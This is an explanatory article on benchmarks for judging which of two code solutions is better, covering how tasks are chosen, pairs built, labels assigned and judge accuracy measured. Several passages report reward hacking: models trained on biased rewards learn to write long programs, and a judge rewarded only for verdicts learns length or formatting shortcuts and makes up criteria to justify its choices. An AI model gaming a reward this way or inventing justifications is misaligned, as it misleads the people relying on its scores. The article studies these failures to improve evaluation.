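# Benchmarks for code preference judgement: choosing tasks, labelling pairs and measuring agreement

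## What a code preference benchmark tests

A code preference benchmark is a collection of programming tasks, each with two candidate solutions and a recorded answer to the question of which one is better. Researchers use such collections to test judges of code. The judge may be a person, but usually it is a language model whose verdicts somebody hopes to rely on when there are too many programs to read or run. A task can be very small. Suppose the instruction asks for a Python function that returns `True` if `n`, a whole number from 0 upwards, is prime and `False` if it is not, and there are two attempts:

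```python
# Candidate A
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True

# Candidate B
def is_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, int(n ** 0.5) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

A code preference benchmark tests whether a judge can pick the better of two pieces of code. Suppose both candidates check whether a number n is prime. Candidate A tries every number from 2 to n − 1 as a divisor. Candidate B stops at the square root of n, which is far less work and still sufficient, since a number with a divisor above its square root always has another below it. But B has no check for small inputs. Given 1, its loop has nothing to try and the function returns `True`, although 1 is not prime. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues,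 2024) shows a similar bug in a pair from its benchmark, CodePrefBench, where one candidate mishandles an input of zero.

### The task and its terms

Liu and colleagues define the code preference task as a choice between two code responses to a user's query, with an optional criterion for choosing. In symbols, a task is (x, A, B, c), where x is the instruction and any surrounding code the judge sees, A and B are the candidates, and c is the criterion, such as correctness, speed or security. Some benchmarks omit c, so the judge must use its own standard. The benchmark also gives each task a label w, which records the answer. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) uses the version without a criterion. Each task has a context, two responses, and a w of −1 or 1 that marks the response the developer chose.

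An oracle is whatever produces the label, which may be wrong. CodePrefBench has four oracles: a test suite (inputs with known correct outputs) for correctness, a count of processor instructions for efficiency, a static analyser for security, and the agreement of three developers for general preference. A static analyser scans source code for known dangerous patterns without running it.

A judge is then a function J(x, A, B, c) that takes an instruction x, two programs A and B, and a criterion c, and returns A or B, or in some benchmarks a tie. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to compare or score solutions. The CodePrefBench prompt contains the instruction, both programs and the criterion. The model is asked for brief feedback on whether the code meets the criterion, and must end with a sentence naming the better program. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025),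 a general-purpose model first writes its own answer to the problem, then compares the candidates with it, and may not declare a tie.

A reward model works differently. It is a model trained to give a solution a numerical score r, and developers commonly train it on pairs in which the better solution is known. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, do this with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

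P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to raise this probability for the better candidate. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 103 and 101 give A the same probability as scores of 3 and 1, about 0.88.

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two candidates directly. In pointwise judging, it scores each candidate alone, and the scores are then compared. Both reward models and LLM judges can do pointwise judging, and LLM judges typically give a score from one to five. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM judges in software engineering, adds a listwise form, in which the judge ranks more than two candidates at once. Scores out of five leave many pairs tied. Pairwise judging avoids these ties, but as Paul and colleagues note, a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that cannot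 occur with numerical scores.

The usual measure of a judge is pair accuracy, the share of pairs on which its choice matches the label:

pair accuracy = (pairs where J(x, A, B, c) = w) / (all pairs)

With two possible answers, random guessing scores 50 per cent however many of the labels are A, because it matches half of the A labels and half of the B labels. A judge that always answers "A" scores the share of labels that are A, so the builders have to balance the order of the candidates. Liu and colleagues shuffle the order evenly, while Jiang and colleagues show every pair in both orders and average the results. This also helps against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever candidate comes first or second.

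A judge that guesses at random scores below 50 per cent if the benchmark allows more than two answers. BigCodeReward, which Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) present in *BigCodeArena*, accepts "tie" as a third answer, so random guessing matches about one label in three.

### One pair, three labels

The two prime-testing functions show how much depends on the criterion. If the question is correctness, the label is A, because any test suite that includes the input 1 passes A and fails B. If the question is speed, the label is B: for the prime number 1,000,003, candidate A carries out 1,000,001 trial divisions and candidate B 999. Now hand both to a developer who must check large numbers in a live program, and ask which one she would use. She may well say neither, since A is too slow for her and B is wrong. BigCodeArena, the voting site behind BigCodeReward, has an option for that, "both bad",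 which the benchmark counts as a tie. So the same two programs get A, B and a tie, and none of the three labels is a mistake. (A second developer might take B and add the missing check. The label would then be B, for reasons that have little to do with a stopwatch.)

CodePrefBench reduces the conflict between speed and correctness by taking its speed pairs from solutions that already work. But personal preference can still affect the choice when both programs are plausible. Mittal and colleagues describe a developer who was writing a function to count, for each day, how many consecutive days immediately before it had a share price no higher than that day's. One suggested completion treated every day alike in a single loop. The other set the first day's value explicitly and started the loop on the second day. By the researchers' criteria, the first completion did better on functional and logical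 grounds and the second did better on clarity, and the developer picked the second.

Even specialists conflate developers' preferences with measured code quality. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) treats code preference as a separate task, which it defines as matching human developers' judgements of correctness, efficiency, security and readability. It describes CodePrefBench in the same terms. But developers labelled only 145 of that benchmark's 1,364 pairs. The labels for the other 1,219 came from test runs, instruction counts and a static analyser. A judge that agrees with those labels is good at finding bugs, slow code and known vulnerabilities, but developers may not prefer its choices.

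### Writing, grading and comparing

Code preference benchmarks are closely related to code generation benchmarks, which evaluate the programs a model writes by running them against tests. The common score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. In a preference benchmark, the model instead judges programs it did not write.

In the other related type of benchmark, the judge assesses one program at a time. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) built *CodeJudge-Eval*, a multiple-choice exam of this kind, from 457 contest-style problems and 1,860 solutions. They ran each solution on every test case and recorded whether it gave the right output, gave a wrong one, crashed, took longer than two seconds or failed to compile. The hardest version of the exam groups these results into nine possible answers, such as "wrong answers only" or "wrong answers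 and timeouts". The easiest version has three: correct, does not compile, and has some other error.

They test judgement because a model might solve a well-known problem by remembering one good solution, but it can hardly remember every bad one. The contest site Codeforces, for example, had published roughly 9,800 problems in 14 years and collected some 270 million submissions, by their account. They illustrate the gap between solving and judging with a problem about digit sums, for which a model writes a correct program but then accepts somebody else's faulty one.

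Grading and comparing are also different tests. Under CodeJudge-Eval's procedure, both prime functions could fail, B for a wrong answer on 1 and A for exceeding two seconds on a large enough prime. When comparing a pair, the judge can assume that one candidate is better. It can succeed by finding a fault in B without establishing that A works, or simply because B looks less careful. A grader has no such information and must decide where the pass mark lies. Pairs do have an advantage for qualities with no natural pass mark, such as readability, because it is much easier to say which of two programs is more readable than to say whether a single program is readable.

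### What the judgements are for

LLM judges are attractive because testing code and having people evaluate it both take a lot of work. He et al. point out that pass@k depends on human effort, since someone has to design the test suites and set up an environment to run the code. They also cite a survey in which 84 per cent of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and expertise involved. For CodePrefBench, Liu et al. used 23.4 person-minutes of developer time per task. A model that could give the same verdicts would be useful in at least three settings, and a bad benchmark would cause different problems in each.

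The simplest use of a preference judge is to pick the best of several samples. Suppose a model solves a task in 40 per cent of its attempts and makes ten attempts. Real attempts are not quite independent, but if they were, at least one would be correct with probability 1 − 0.6^10, or about 99 per cent. A perfect judge would then pick a correct program nearly every time. A judge that picks at random would do so 40 per cent of the time, which is no better than making a single attempt.

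The same idea now extends to coding agents, models that edit files and run commands over many steps. *SWE-RM* (2025) uses a reward model to choose among 32 complete runs per task. Scoring each run separately takes 32 judgements, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 496. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) still compares pairs, but does so in a tournament and submits the highest scorer as the answer. Both methods require every run to be finished before the judge can choose. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), the judge instead chooses among possible next actions during the run, so the candidates may be just two shell commands.

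A benchmark is poorly suited to this use if its wrong candidates are too crude. The faults in a strong model's output are subtle, so a judge can score well on such a benchmark and still miss the one good program among ten plausible ones. For that reason, Jiang and colleagues took their candidates from leading models of the time. The score is informative if the pairs are hard enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general benchmark for reward models, finds that accuracy of this sort is a good guide to how well a model picks the best of several samples.

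The second use is training by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs, each program receives a reward, and training makes programs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from test results. Paul and colleagues object that this limits training to self-contained programs that have tests, while most code depends on other code. They also object that tests written by language models are often brittle or wrong. A reward model needs neither tests nor a working installation, and it can also score readability. *CodeScaler* (2026) uses a single reward model both to supply the reward in training and to pick the best of several samples afterwards.

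A biased preference does much more harm in training than in selection. A selector that overrates long programs makes some poor picks, but if the same preference is used as a reward, the model learns to write long programs and keeps learning this throughout training. This is called reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without the quality that the scores should measure. *CodeScaler* reports that earlier attempts to train code models with reward models often suffered from reward hacking and unstable training. A benchmark should expose a weak reward model before anyone trains with it, but a benchmark whose own labels favour long programs would rank reward models with the same bias too highly.

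*RewardBench 2* describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores were associated with worse results after training.

The third use is comparing models with one another. AutoCodeArena, which Zhuo and colleagues built alongside BigCodeReward, takes 600 prompts and has Claude-3.7-Sonnet compare each model's program with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4.1. It still runs the programs and shows the judge their output, so the judge replaces only the human voters. Jiang and colleagues instead study judges that only read the code, arguing that execution environments become a burden when there are very many solutions to check.

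A judge's errors carry over into the ranking it produces. If the judge is biased towards one style, adding prompts won't average out the error, because it will overrate every model that writes in that style on every prompt. Zhuo and colleagues left Claude-3.7-Sonnet, their judge, out of the ranking in case it favoured its own work. If a benchmark failed to detect such a bias, people would trust the ranking more than they should.

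### The five main benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how well judges perform comes from five benchmarks. TRACE is a framework for diagnosing judges, but the developer choices it draws on also serve as a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Source | Year | Size | Type of task | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodePrefBench | Liu and colleagues | 2024 | 1,364 pairs | Short programs, compared on correctness, efficiency, security or general preference | Tests, instruction counts, static analyser, three developers |
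| CodeJudgeBench | Jiang and colleagues | 2025 | 5,352 pairs | Contest problems: writing code, repairing it, writing unit tests | Unit tests and known correct outputs |
| BigCodeReward | Zhuo and colleagues | 2025 | 4,731 votes | Live chat requests, such as web pages, games and diagrams | The user's vote after seeing the code run |
| TRACE | Mittal and colleagues | 2026 | About 500 pairs in each of three settings | Code completion, chat and instructed edits | The user's own choice |
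| Themis-CodeRewardBench | Paul and colleagues | 2026 | About 8,900 pairs | Five criteria in eight programming languages | Mixed: tests, measured speed, static analysis, human checks, agreement among language models |

CodeJudgeBench tests only whether a judge picks the correct candidate, and BigCodeReward and TRACE test only whether it picks the one a user preferred. CodePrefBench and Themis-CodeRewardBench mix several criteria, so their overall averages depend on how many pairs of each kind they contain. Themis-CodeRewardBench also takes 173 of its security pairs from CodePrefBench, so a flaw in those pairs would affect both benchmarks.

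## Choosing the tasks and building the pairs

A code preference benchmark needs a set of programming tasks and two candidate solutions for each. The choice of tasks and the choice of candidates can both make the scores misleading. If the tasks are well-known exercises, the judge may have been trained on the answers. If people wrote all the good candidates and a language model wrote all the bad ones, the judge can score well just by distinguishing human code from model code.

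### Four sources of tasks

Tasks come from short function exercises, programming contests, live user sessions and changes to real software projects. No source is best in every respect, and the tasks that most resemble a developer's work are usually the hardest to label.

| Source | Realism | Languages | Ease of labelling | Risk that judges saw it in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short function exercises | Low | Mainly Python, with some translations | Very easy, tests exist | High |
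| Dated contest problems | Low, though the algorithms can be hard | Few in most benchmarks, many on the contest sites | Easy, tests exist | Low at first, then rising |
| Live user sessions | High | Ten to several dozen | Hard, often only the user's choice | Low until publication |
| Repository changes and agent patches | High | Depends on the projects | Tests exist, but each project needs its own installation | High for well-known public projects |

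HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain 164 and 378 short Python exercises, respectively. In one exercise, the task is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. Every exercise has a human-written reference solution and a large set of tests, so a benchmark builder can label a new candidate solution in seconds, though passing the tests may not prove that it is correct. Liu and colleagues took CodePrefBench's correctness pairs from these two collections.

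Such exercises are a poor model of real work. Paul and colleagues complain that the code in reward model benchmarks consists entirely of working and buggy Python solutions from a few elementary and dated collections. Translating the solutions adds languages but keeps the same problems. HumanEvalPack, a version of HumanEval with bugs inserted by hand, covers C++, Go, Java and JavaScript as well as Python, and Themis-CodeRewardBench takes 628 pairs from it. Reward models now score so high on these pairs that Paul and colleagues no longer consider the pairs a useful indicator.

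Using contest problems with known dates gives some protection against testing a judge on problems from its training data. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench on LiveCodeBench's sixth release, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A judge whose training data stopped at the end of 2023 cannot have been trained on a problem from 2024. But a model whose training data run into 2026 may have been trained on any of the 1,055 problems, and on the pairs too, which Jiang and colleagues have put online. (This point about CodeJudgeBench follows from the dates but does not appear in any of the papers.) Jiang and colleagues plan to keep adding new problems, which would help for as long as they continue.

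Contest problems are harder than function exercises and nearly as easy to label, because the problem statement specifies what the program must output. But they are self-contained puzzles, and Paul and colleagues found that most reward models did substantially worse on code from real project changes than on contest code. A good score on contest problems may therefore not mean a good score on project code. One advantage of contests is that they attract programmers who use many languages. RunBugRun, one of the sources of Themis-CodeRewardBench, supplies 2,430 pairs in seven languages from the sites AtCoder and Aizu.

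Live sessions contain the requests that people actually make. Zhuo and colleagues collected 14,123 conversations on BigCodeArena in five months, from more than 500 IP addresses. The code was in ten languages and ran in eight environments, including web frameworks, a game library and a diagram tool. Automatic clustering gave no clear topics, so four of the researchers read half of the prompts and settled on six topics: web design, games, diagrams, creative coding, scientific computing and problem solving, which is the only one that looks much like HumanEval+.

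The sample is somewhat filtered, though. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers and asked them to vary their prompts and continue each conversation for at least two exchanges. They then dropped every conversation that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes. So BigCodeReward has no requests that a model resolved on its first attempt, which may be the most common kind.

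Mittal and colleagues took their pairs for TRACE from three existing collections of developers' choices, each covering between 39 and 57 programming languages. In their view, contest problems and polished code from well-maintained projects don't reflect the messy, half-specified conditions in which developers work. Vague requests are also hard to label. One BigCodeArena user asked for a watery rose at night, and a test suite can't measure which of two roses is better. The label has to be the user's own choice, and another user might have chosen differently.

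A new session cannot be in the training data of a judge that already exists, but this advantage ends soon after the builders publish the session. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, handles this by periodically selecting new sessions. Its pipeline also recovers the user's files and software environment, so an agent can work on the request in a setting close to the original.

Real software projects can supply tasks that are realistic and have tests. Each task in SWE-bench, the best-known collection, combines an issue (a bug report or request on the site GitHub) with the change the project's maintainers accepted in response, and with tests that fail before the change and pass after it. A coding agent's answer to the issue is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. None of the five main preference benchmarks uses agents' patches, but *SWEPatchTest* (2026) has 82,579 patches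 from a variety of models and agents for 619 tasks, already separated into correct and incorrect pools. A builder could make preference pairs by drawing one patch from each pool.

Labelling new patches takes more effort than labelling contest answers. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running the code can require a separate setup for every task. The tasks also vary more than their names suggest. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, three of which are labelled feature implementation. FEA-Bench uses changes that add functions or classes, and gives the agent their signatures. FeatBench uses changes that only modify existing functions, and gives no signatures. FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines of working code for the agent to restore. Shayanfar and colleagues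 then measured how widely each reference change spread through the project, how much it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. Any two benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mostly of bug fixes.

Public projects also have the problem that the accepted fix is online, where any model can train on it. Sometimes the task itself contains the fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual study of 251 patches for SWE-bench in which 32.67 per cent of the issue descriptions contained the complete solution. With such an issue, a judge only has to see which patch matches the description. The same paper cites evidence that models do worse on issues from outside SWE-bench, as one would expect if they had memorised part of it. *Patch correctness in automated program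 repair* (2026) lists among its sources a February 2026 audit by OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

### Checking for contamination

Contamination is overlap between a benchmark and a judge's training data. In a preference benchmark, it does the most harm when the training data includes only one candidate of a pair, because the judge can then pick the familiar one.

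Liu and colleagues checked for overlap by searching the two datasets on which they had trained their own judges, the CodeFavor models, for the closest match to each piece of code in CodePrefBench. They scored similarity using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Fewer edits give a higher score. Only 0.1 to 1.7 per cent of the better candidates had a match scoring above 80. For comparison, they cite an earlier study by Riddell and colleagues, which compared MBPP and HumanEval with the Stack, a large public collection of code, and found matches above 80 for 50.8 per cent of MBPP and 63.4 per cent of HumanEval.

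The method can err in both directions. Liu and colleagues show two functions that score exactly 80, although one checks whether a word has an even number of letters and the other checks whether a dictionary is empty. They share only the shape of a short `if` and `else`. A copied program can also score below 80 if somebody has renamed its variables. The low figure covers only the better candidates, and Liu and colleagues mention that the worse candidates resembled the worse code in the training data more closely.

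A bigger limitation is that the check covers only the data used to train CodeFavor, and not the earlier training data of its base models or the training data of Claude, Llama and the other judges in the study. The comparison figures are worrying for those judges because the correct candidates in CodePrefBench's correctness set are the human-written solutions of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the extended versions of the two collections that Riddell and colleagues examined. If a judge's training data included the Stack or something like it, roughly half or more of the correct candidates may have resembled code in it, while the wrong ones, being one-off failures of a language model, probably did not. Liu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Their results suggest that the judges of 2024 gained little from any such overlap, since the best of them got only 68.9 per cent of these pairs right, but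 a much higher score from a newer model would be harder to interpret.

Paul and colleagues separate their test and training data by date and project. The project changes they collected for Themis-CodeRewardBench date from June 2019 to January 2021, those used to train their own reward models date from before March 2019, and no project appears in both groups. This makes the test fair for their models, but a general language model whose training data includes GitHub up to last year may have been trained on all of the test changes.

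### Two recipes in CodePrefBench

For the correctness set, Liu and colleagues started from the 542 exercises in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and proceeded as follows:

1. They took the human-written reference solution as the correct candidate.
2. From existing model-written solutions to the same exercise, they took ones that had failed a test.
3. They formed at most two pairs per exercise, each with a correct and a wrong candidate.

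The set has 660 pairs, instead of the 1,084 that two from each of the 542 exercises would give, because some easy exercises had no wrong solutions available. The set therefore leans towards exercises that were somewhat difficult for the models of the time. It also covers fewer problems than its size suggests, since the 660 pairs could come from as few as 330 exercises, and two pairs from the same exercise test much the same understanding.

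The developer set needed a different procedure, because the label is a matter of preference and both candidates may work. Liu and colleagues took 148 tasks from BigCodeBench-Hard and 161 from LBPP, two recent collections of Python problems. They used DeepSeek V2 to write eight solutions to each task at a temperature of 0.8. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words, so a high value gives more varied solutions.) From the 28 possible pairs for each task, they kept the one with the largest edit distance, meaning the two programs that would take the most editing to turn into each other. Three developers then compared the candidates, and 145 of the 309 pairs had no conflicting preferences.

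Choosing the most different pair makes sense if the aim is to give the developers something to choose between, since they would mostly have no preference between two solutions that differ only in a variable name. But when the eight solutions vary in length, the rule favours pairs of one long and one short program, a side effect that Liu and colleagues do not discuss. If seven solutions are 300 characters long and the eighth is 900, turning a short one into the long one takes at least 600 insertions, while no two short ones can be more than 300 edits apart. The long solution is therefore certain to be in the pair. A judge that prefers long or short programs will look better or worse on such pairs than it would on ordinary ones.

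Developers often face much smaller differences. In Mittal and colleagues' data, the two candidates typically differ by 5 lines in code completion, 9 lines in instructed edits and 123 lines in chat. The candidates are really two separate programs only in chat. The developer set of CodePrefBench is closer to chat, so a judge that does well on it may still do poorly on two nearly identical completions.

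### CodeJudgeBench's recipe

Jiang and colleagues built pairs the same way for three kinds of task. They had a model answer each problem several times, sorted the answers into good and bad, and drew one of each at random.

In code generation, the model receives a contest problem and writes a program. An answer is good if it passes all of LiveCodeBench's tests for the problem and bad if it fails any. Jiang and colleagues used seven source models, the models that write the candidates, and kept each one's pairs separate. When a model's answers to a problem were all good or all bad, they dropped the problem for that model. This left 2,103 of the 7,385 pairs possible with 1,055 problems and seven models.

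For code repair, Jiang and colleagues gave a model one of the wrong programs from the code generation task, together with the error message from the failed test, and asked for a corrected version. They tested several corrections and again paired a good one with a bad one. The judge sees the problem, the faulty program, the error message and the two repairs. Three source models produced 2,409 such pairs, more than all seven produced for code generation. One likely reason is that a problem a model failed every time can't provide a generation pair but still provides faulty programs to repair.

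For unit test generation, the model receives a problem and an input and predicts the correct output instead of writing a program. Jiang and colleagues compared each prediction with the known output, then paired a correct test with an incorrect one for a different input. The judge must decide which test has the right output, which may mean working through an algorithm by hand. This gave 840 pairs, bringing the total to 5,352.

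Dropping the one-sided problems has a strong effect on what is left. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts include at least one success and one failure is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

The chance that five attempts include both a correct and an incorrect solution is 94 per cent if the model solves the problem half the time, 23 per cent if it solves it 95 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent if it solves it 99 per cent of the time. So the pairs come mostly from problems near the limit of the source model's ability, and the set of problems differs from model to model. In code generation, 430 problems were usable with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 200 with Claude-4-Opus.

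Many of the bad answers are mistakes by a model that usually solves the problem. In a related experiment with five answers per problem, Jiang and colleagues had 256 usable problems for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and the model had solved 158 of them in four attempts out of five. The benchmark is well suited to testing judges that pick the best of several samples, since those candidates also come from one model. It is less useful for comparing programs by two different models, or by a person and a model.

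### Clues to the author

A provenance cue is a sign of who or what wrote a candidate, which a judge can use to guess the label without assessing quality. CodePrefBench's correctness set has an obvious one, because a person wrote every correct candidate and a language model wrote every wrong one. A judge that could tell human code from model code would score 100 per cent without finding a bug or even reading the instruction.

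The cue can also mislead a judge. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own output. If they also favour machine-written code in general, this bias pushes them towards the wrong candidate in all 660 pairs. The existing language models in the study scored between 48.5 and 68.9 per cent on the set, so they were clearly not exploiting the cue fully. But the scores don't distinguish errors caused by missing a bug from errors caused by preferring the style of the buggy code, and Liu and colleagues report no test that would separate the two.

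The danger is greater for judges that learn from pairs of the same kind. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *RIGHTDIFF* how a model rewarded only for reaching the right verdict quickly learns that length or formatting predicts the label, then makes up plausible criteria to justify its choice. If the pairs set human-written code against machine-written code, authorship would be just as easy a shortcut. A judge trained this way could do very well on CodePrefBench's correctness set but fail when comparing two programs by the same author.

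CodeJudgeBench and CodePrefBench's developer set avoid most of the problem because the same model wrote both candidates in each pair. RunBugRun does something similar with human code by grouping submissions by user. Some clues may remain. A model's failed attempt may be longer than its successful one, or the text around the code may sound less sure, and Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better on average when they saw that text. Whether a judge should use such clues depends on the benchmark's purpose. A hesitant explanation is evidence about the code, but a judge that relies on it has not checked the program itself.

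In BigCodeReward, each pair comes from two different models. Zhuo and colleagues hide the models' names from the voters, but a judge may still recognise a model by its style. Since o3-mini and o1-mini won far more of their comparisons than the Qwen2.5 models did, a judge that did so could beat chance by always choosing the stronger model. The same may be true of TRACE, where the two candidates in a completion or chat pair also come from different models. None of these papers reports how often a judge could be right using this method.

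A simple test would be to give a judge the two candidates without the instruction, or to train a small classifier on only length, variable names and layout. If either beats 50 per cent on correctness pairs, part of every judge's score may not reflect correctness.

### Planted bugs

Another way to remove the author's style is to break a correct program, so that the two candidates differ only in the bug. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) builds its pairs this way from HumanEval and BigCodeBench, to prevent a model from treating variable names or code length as signs of a bug. It uses 20 small edits called mutation operators, one of which replaces a condition such as `if a:` with `if True:`. It then runs each edited program, or mutant, against the benchmark's tests and keeps only the mutants that fail.

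The filter is necessary because some edits don't change what the code does. Candidate A, the slower of the two prime-testing functions in the opening example, begins by returning `False` if `n < 2`. Changing this condition to `n <= 1` leaves the function's behaviour the same, so neither candidate would be better. Changing it to `n < 1` makes the function treat 1 as prime, as candidate B does, which a test can detect. This second mutant and the original form a usable pair that differs by a single character.

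Mutants are easy to produce in large numbers and carry no clues about where the code came from, but they seem to be easier to catch than the mistakes that models make. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests this on hardware designs, which are written in code that describes circuits. Twelve models reviewed real bugs by language models and artificial mutants of the same designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 mutants, and ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants. *RTLReviewBench* suggests that this is because a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. Both miss rates are low, and the models graded single designs, so the gap may differ for pairs of ordinary programs.

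The quality of planted bugs depends heavily on who inserts them. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into a model's answers. These bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than those human raters had noticed in ordinary use. The comparison slightly overstates the planted bugs' relative difficulty, because it includes only natural bugs that a rater had already noticed. In *WitnessGym* (2026), an automated system injected bugs into real projects, and blinded comparisons found them difficult to distinguish from the projects' historical bugs. Planted bugs can therefore be hard to spot and look realistic, but they may still be the wrong mixture. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* acknowledges that its inserted bugs do not follow the natural distribution of model errors. A judge could be excellent at catching swapped comparison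 signs but poor at catching misread instructions, and a benchmark of mutants would reveal only the strength.

Language models can insert bugs too, but they sometimes add text that gives the bug away. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples from DebugBench, a collection whose bugs GPT-4 inserted. Some programs contain a comment marking the bug's location. In others, the word "bug" appears in a variable's value or in the middle of a broken expression. A judge could get these right by reading the English, without understanding the program. The paper's remedy is to train a model to write only the lines that change between the correct and the buggy version, and then filter the results, which leaves 10,310 pairs. Themis-CodeRewardBench takes 724 pairs from DebugEval, which draws partly on DebugBench, so its users might want to search those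 pairs for the same giveaways.

The simplest precaution is to strip out the comments. Liu and colleagues do this by default for correctness, efficiency and security, because comments should not affect those judgements. They also worry that a model's comments can make faulty code seem correct, and their judges did worse on correctness when the comments stayed in. Stripping comments leaves telltale variable names in place, and it removes information that a human reviewer would normally have. Liu and colleagues keep the comments in the developer set, where a clear comment may be a good reason to prefer a program.

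### What makes a pair difficult

Jiang and colleagues chose strong source models because their errors are subtle, and some of these models' pairs were much harder to judge than others. When twelve judges compared only the code and its comments, their average accuracy was 79 per cent on pairs by Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 69 per cent on pairs by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 62 per cent on pairs by Gemini-2.5-Pro.

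This is weaker evidence for subtle errors than it looks, because each model's pairs come from a different set of problems. A strong model solves the easy problems every time, so those problems yield no pairs, and its remaining pairs may be difficult only because the problems are. The share of hard pairs also doesn't rise consistently with the strength of the source model. Jiang and colleagues graded 40 per cent of the code generation pairs from the small Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as hard, against 33 per cent of those from the much larger Claude-4-Opus.

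*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) controlled for the choice of problems by using patches from 35 public coding-agent submissions for the same 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. Three judge models decided whether each patch solved its issue. With the task and test result controlled for, the judges still accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. In a follow-up with eight versions of a different agent, the average rank correlation between a version's capability and the share of its failed patches that the judges accepted was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The judges graded single patches rather than pairs, but the fault is equally hard to see in both cases.

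*Variation in Verification* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the pattern. It combines 15 models that write answers with 15 that check them, and finds that weak models make more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which are easy to reject. *Hard2Verify* (2025) also finds, in mathematics, that checkers spot a weaker model's errors more easily than a stronger model's. If this continues, then as models improve, a preference benchmark will get easier relative to the work judges do in practice, even if nobody trains on it, because the errors in new code will become harder to spot while those in the benchmark stay the same.

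CodeJudgeBench also divides its pairs into easy, medium and hard. Jiang and colleagues based difficulty on the judges' own results, counting a pair as hard if only a small share of the top-performing judges gets it right. This guarantees that the judges used for the sorting get low scores on the hard pairs, even if no pair is really harder than any other.

Suppose that three judges assess 1,000 equally difficult pairs. Each judge has an 80 per cent chance of being right on any pair, regardless of what the others answer. Call a pair easy if all three are right, medium if two are, and hard if one or none is. On average, this is the result:

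| Split | Pairs | Accuracy of the three judges | Accuracy of a fourth judge, equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 512 | 100% | 80% |
| Medium | 384 | 67% | 80% |
| Hard | 104 | 31% | 80% |

The three judges score far below chance on the hard pairs, although each has an 80 per cent probability of judging any pair correctly. The hard pairs are only the ones on which these judges happened to be unlucky. A fourth judge with the same ability, who took no part in the sorting, scores 80 per cent throughout. Anyone who saw only the last row of the table would think that the fourth judge was far better than the other three.

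The real hard split shows the expected pattern, with 21 of the 26 judges scoring below 50 per cent on it in code generation. Claude-3.7-Sonnet gets 66 per cent of all the pairs right but only 43 per cent of the hard ones. AceCodeRM-7B, a small reward model, gets 54 per cent overall and 51 per cent on the hard pairs, so it appears to beat Claude-3.7-Sonnet on those. In code repair, the same reward model gets 37 per cent of the easy pairs right and 51 per cent of the hard ones, which makes no sense if "easy" and "hard" describe only the pairs.

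Judges must share some of their mistakes, so bad luck cannot be the whole explanation. Only top-performing models took part in the sorting, so Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, which scored 53 per cent overall, presumably did not. If the judges' errors were independent, as in the example, it should have scored about 53 per cent on the hard pairs too, but it scored 43 per cent. On some of the hard pairs the wrong candidate probably looks better to nearly every model, and on others the label may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues do not separate these two groups from the pairs on which the sorting judges were merely unlucky.

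Comparing judges on the whole set is therefore safer than comparing them on the hard split, especially when one of them is newer than the benchmark. A builder who wants a hard split can use one group of judges to sort the pairs and report scores only for other judges, or define difficulty without using judges at all. MBPPPlusFix-Hard, a set of 37 Python pairs in Themis-CodeRewardBench, takes the second approach by using wrong programs that pass most but not all of their tests. Paul and colleagues found that most reward models could not reliably tell these programs from correct ones, and the way the pairs were selected did not cause the low scores.

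## Labelling correctness by running tests

Benchmark builders usually judge correctness with a test suite. They run both candidates on every input, label a candidate good if it passes every test and bad if it fails any, and keep the pair if one candidate is good and the other is bad. If both pass or both fail, the pair gets no label from the tests, and Liu and colleagues leave such ties out of CodePrefBench.

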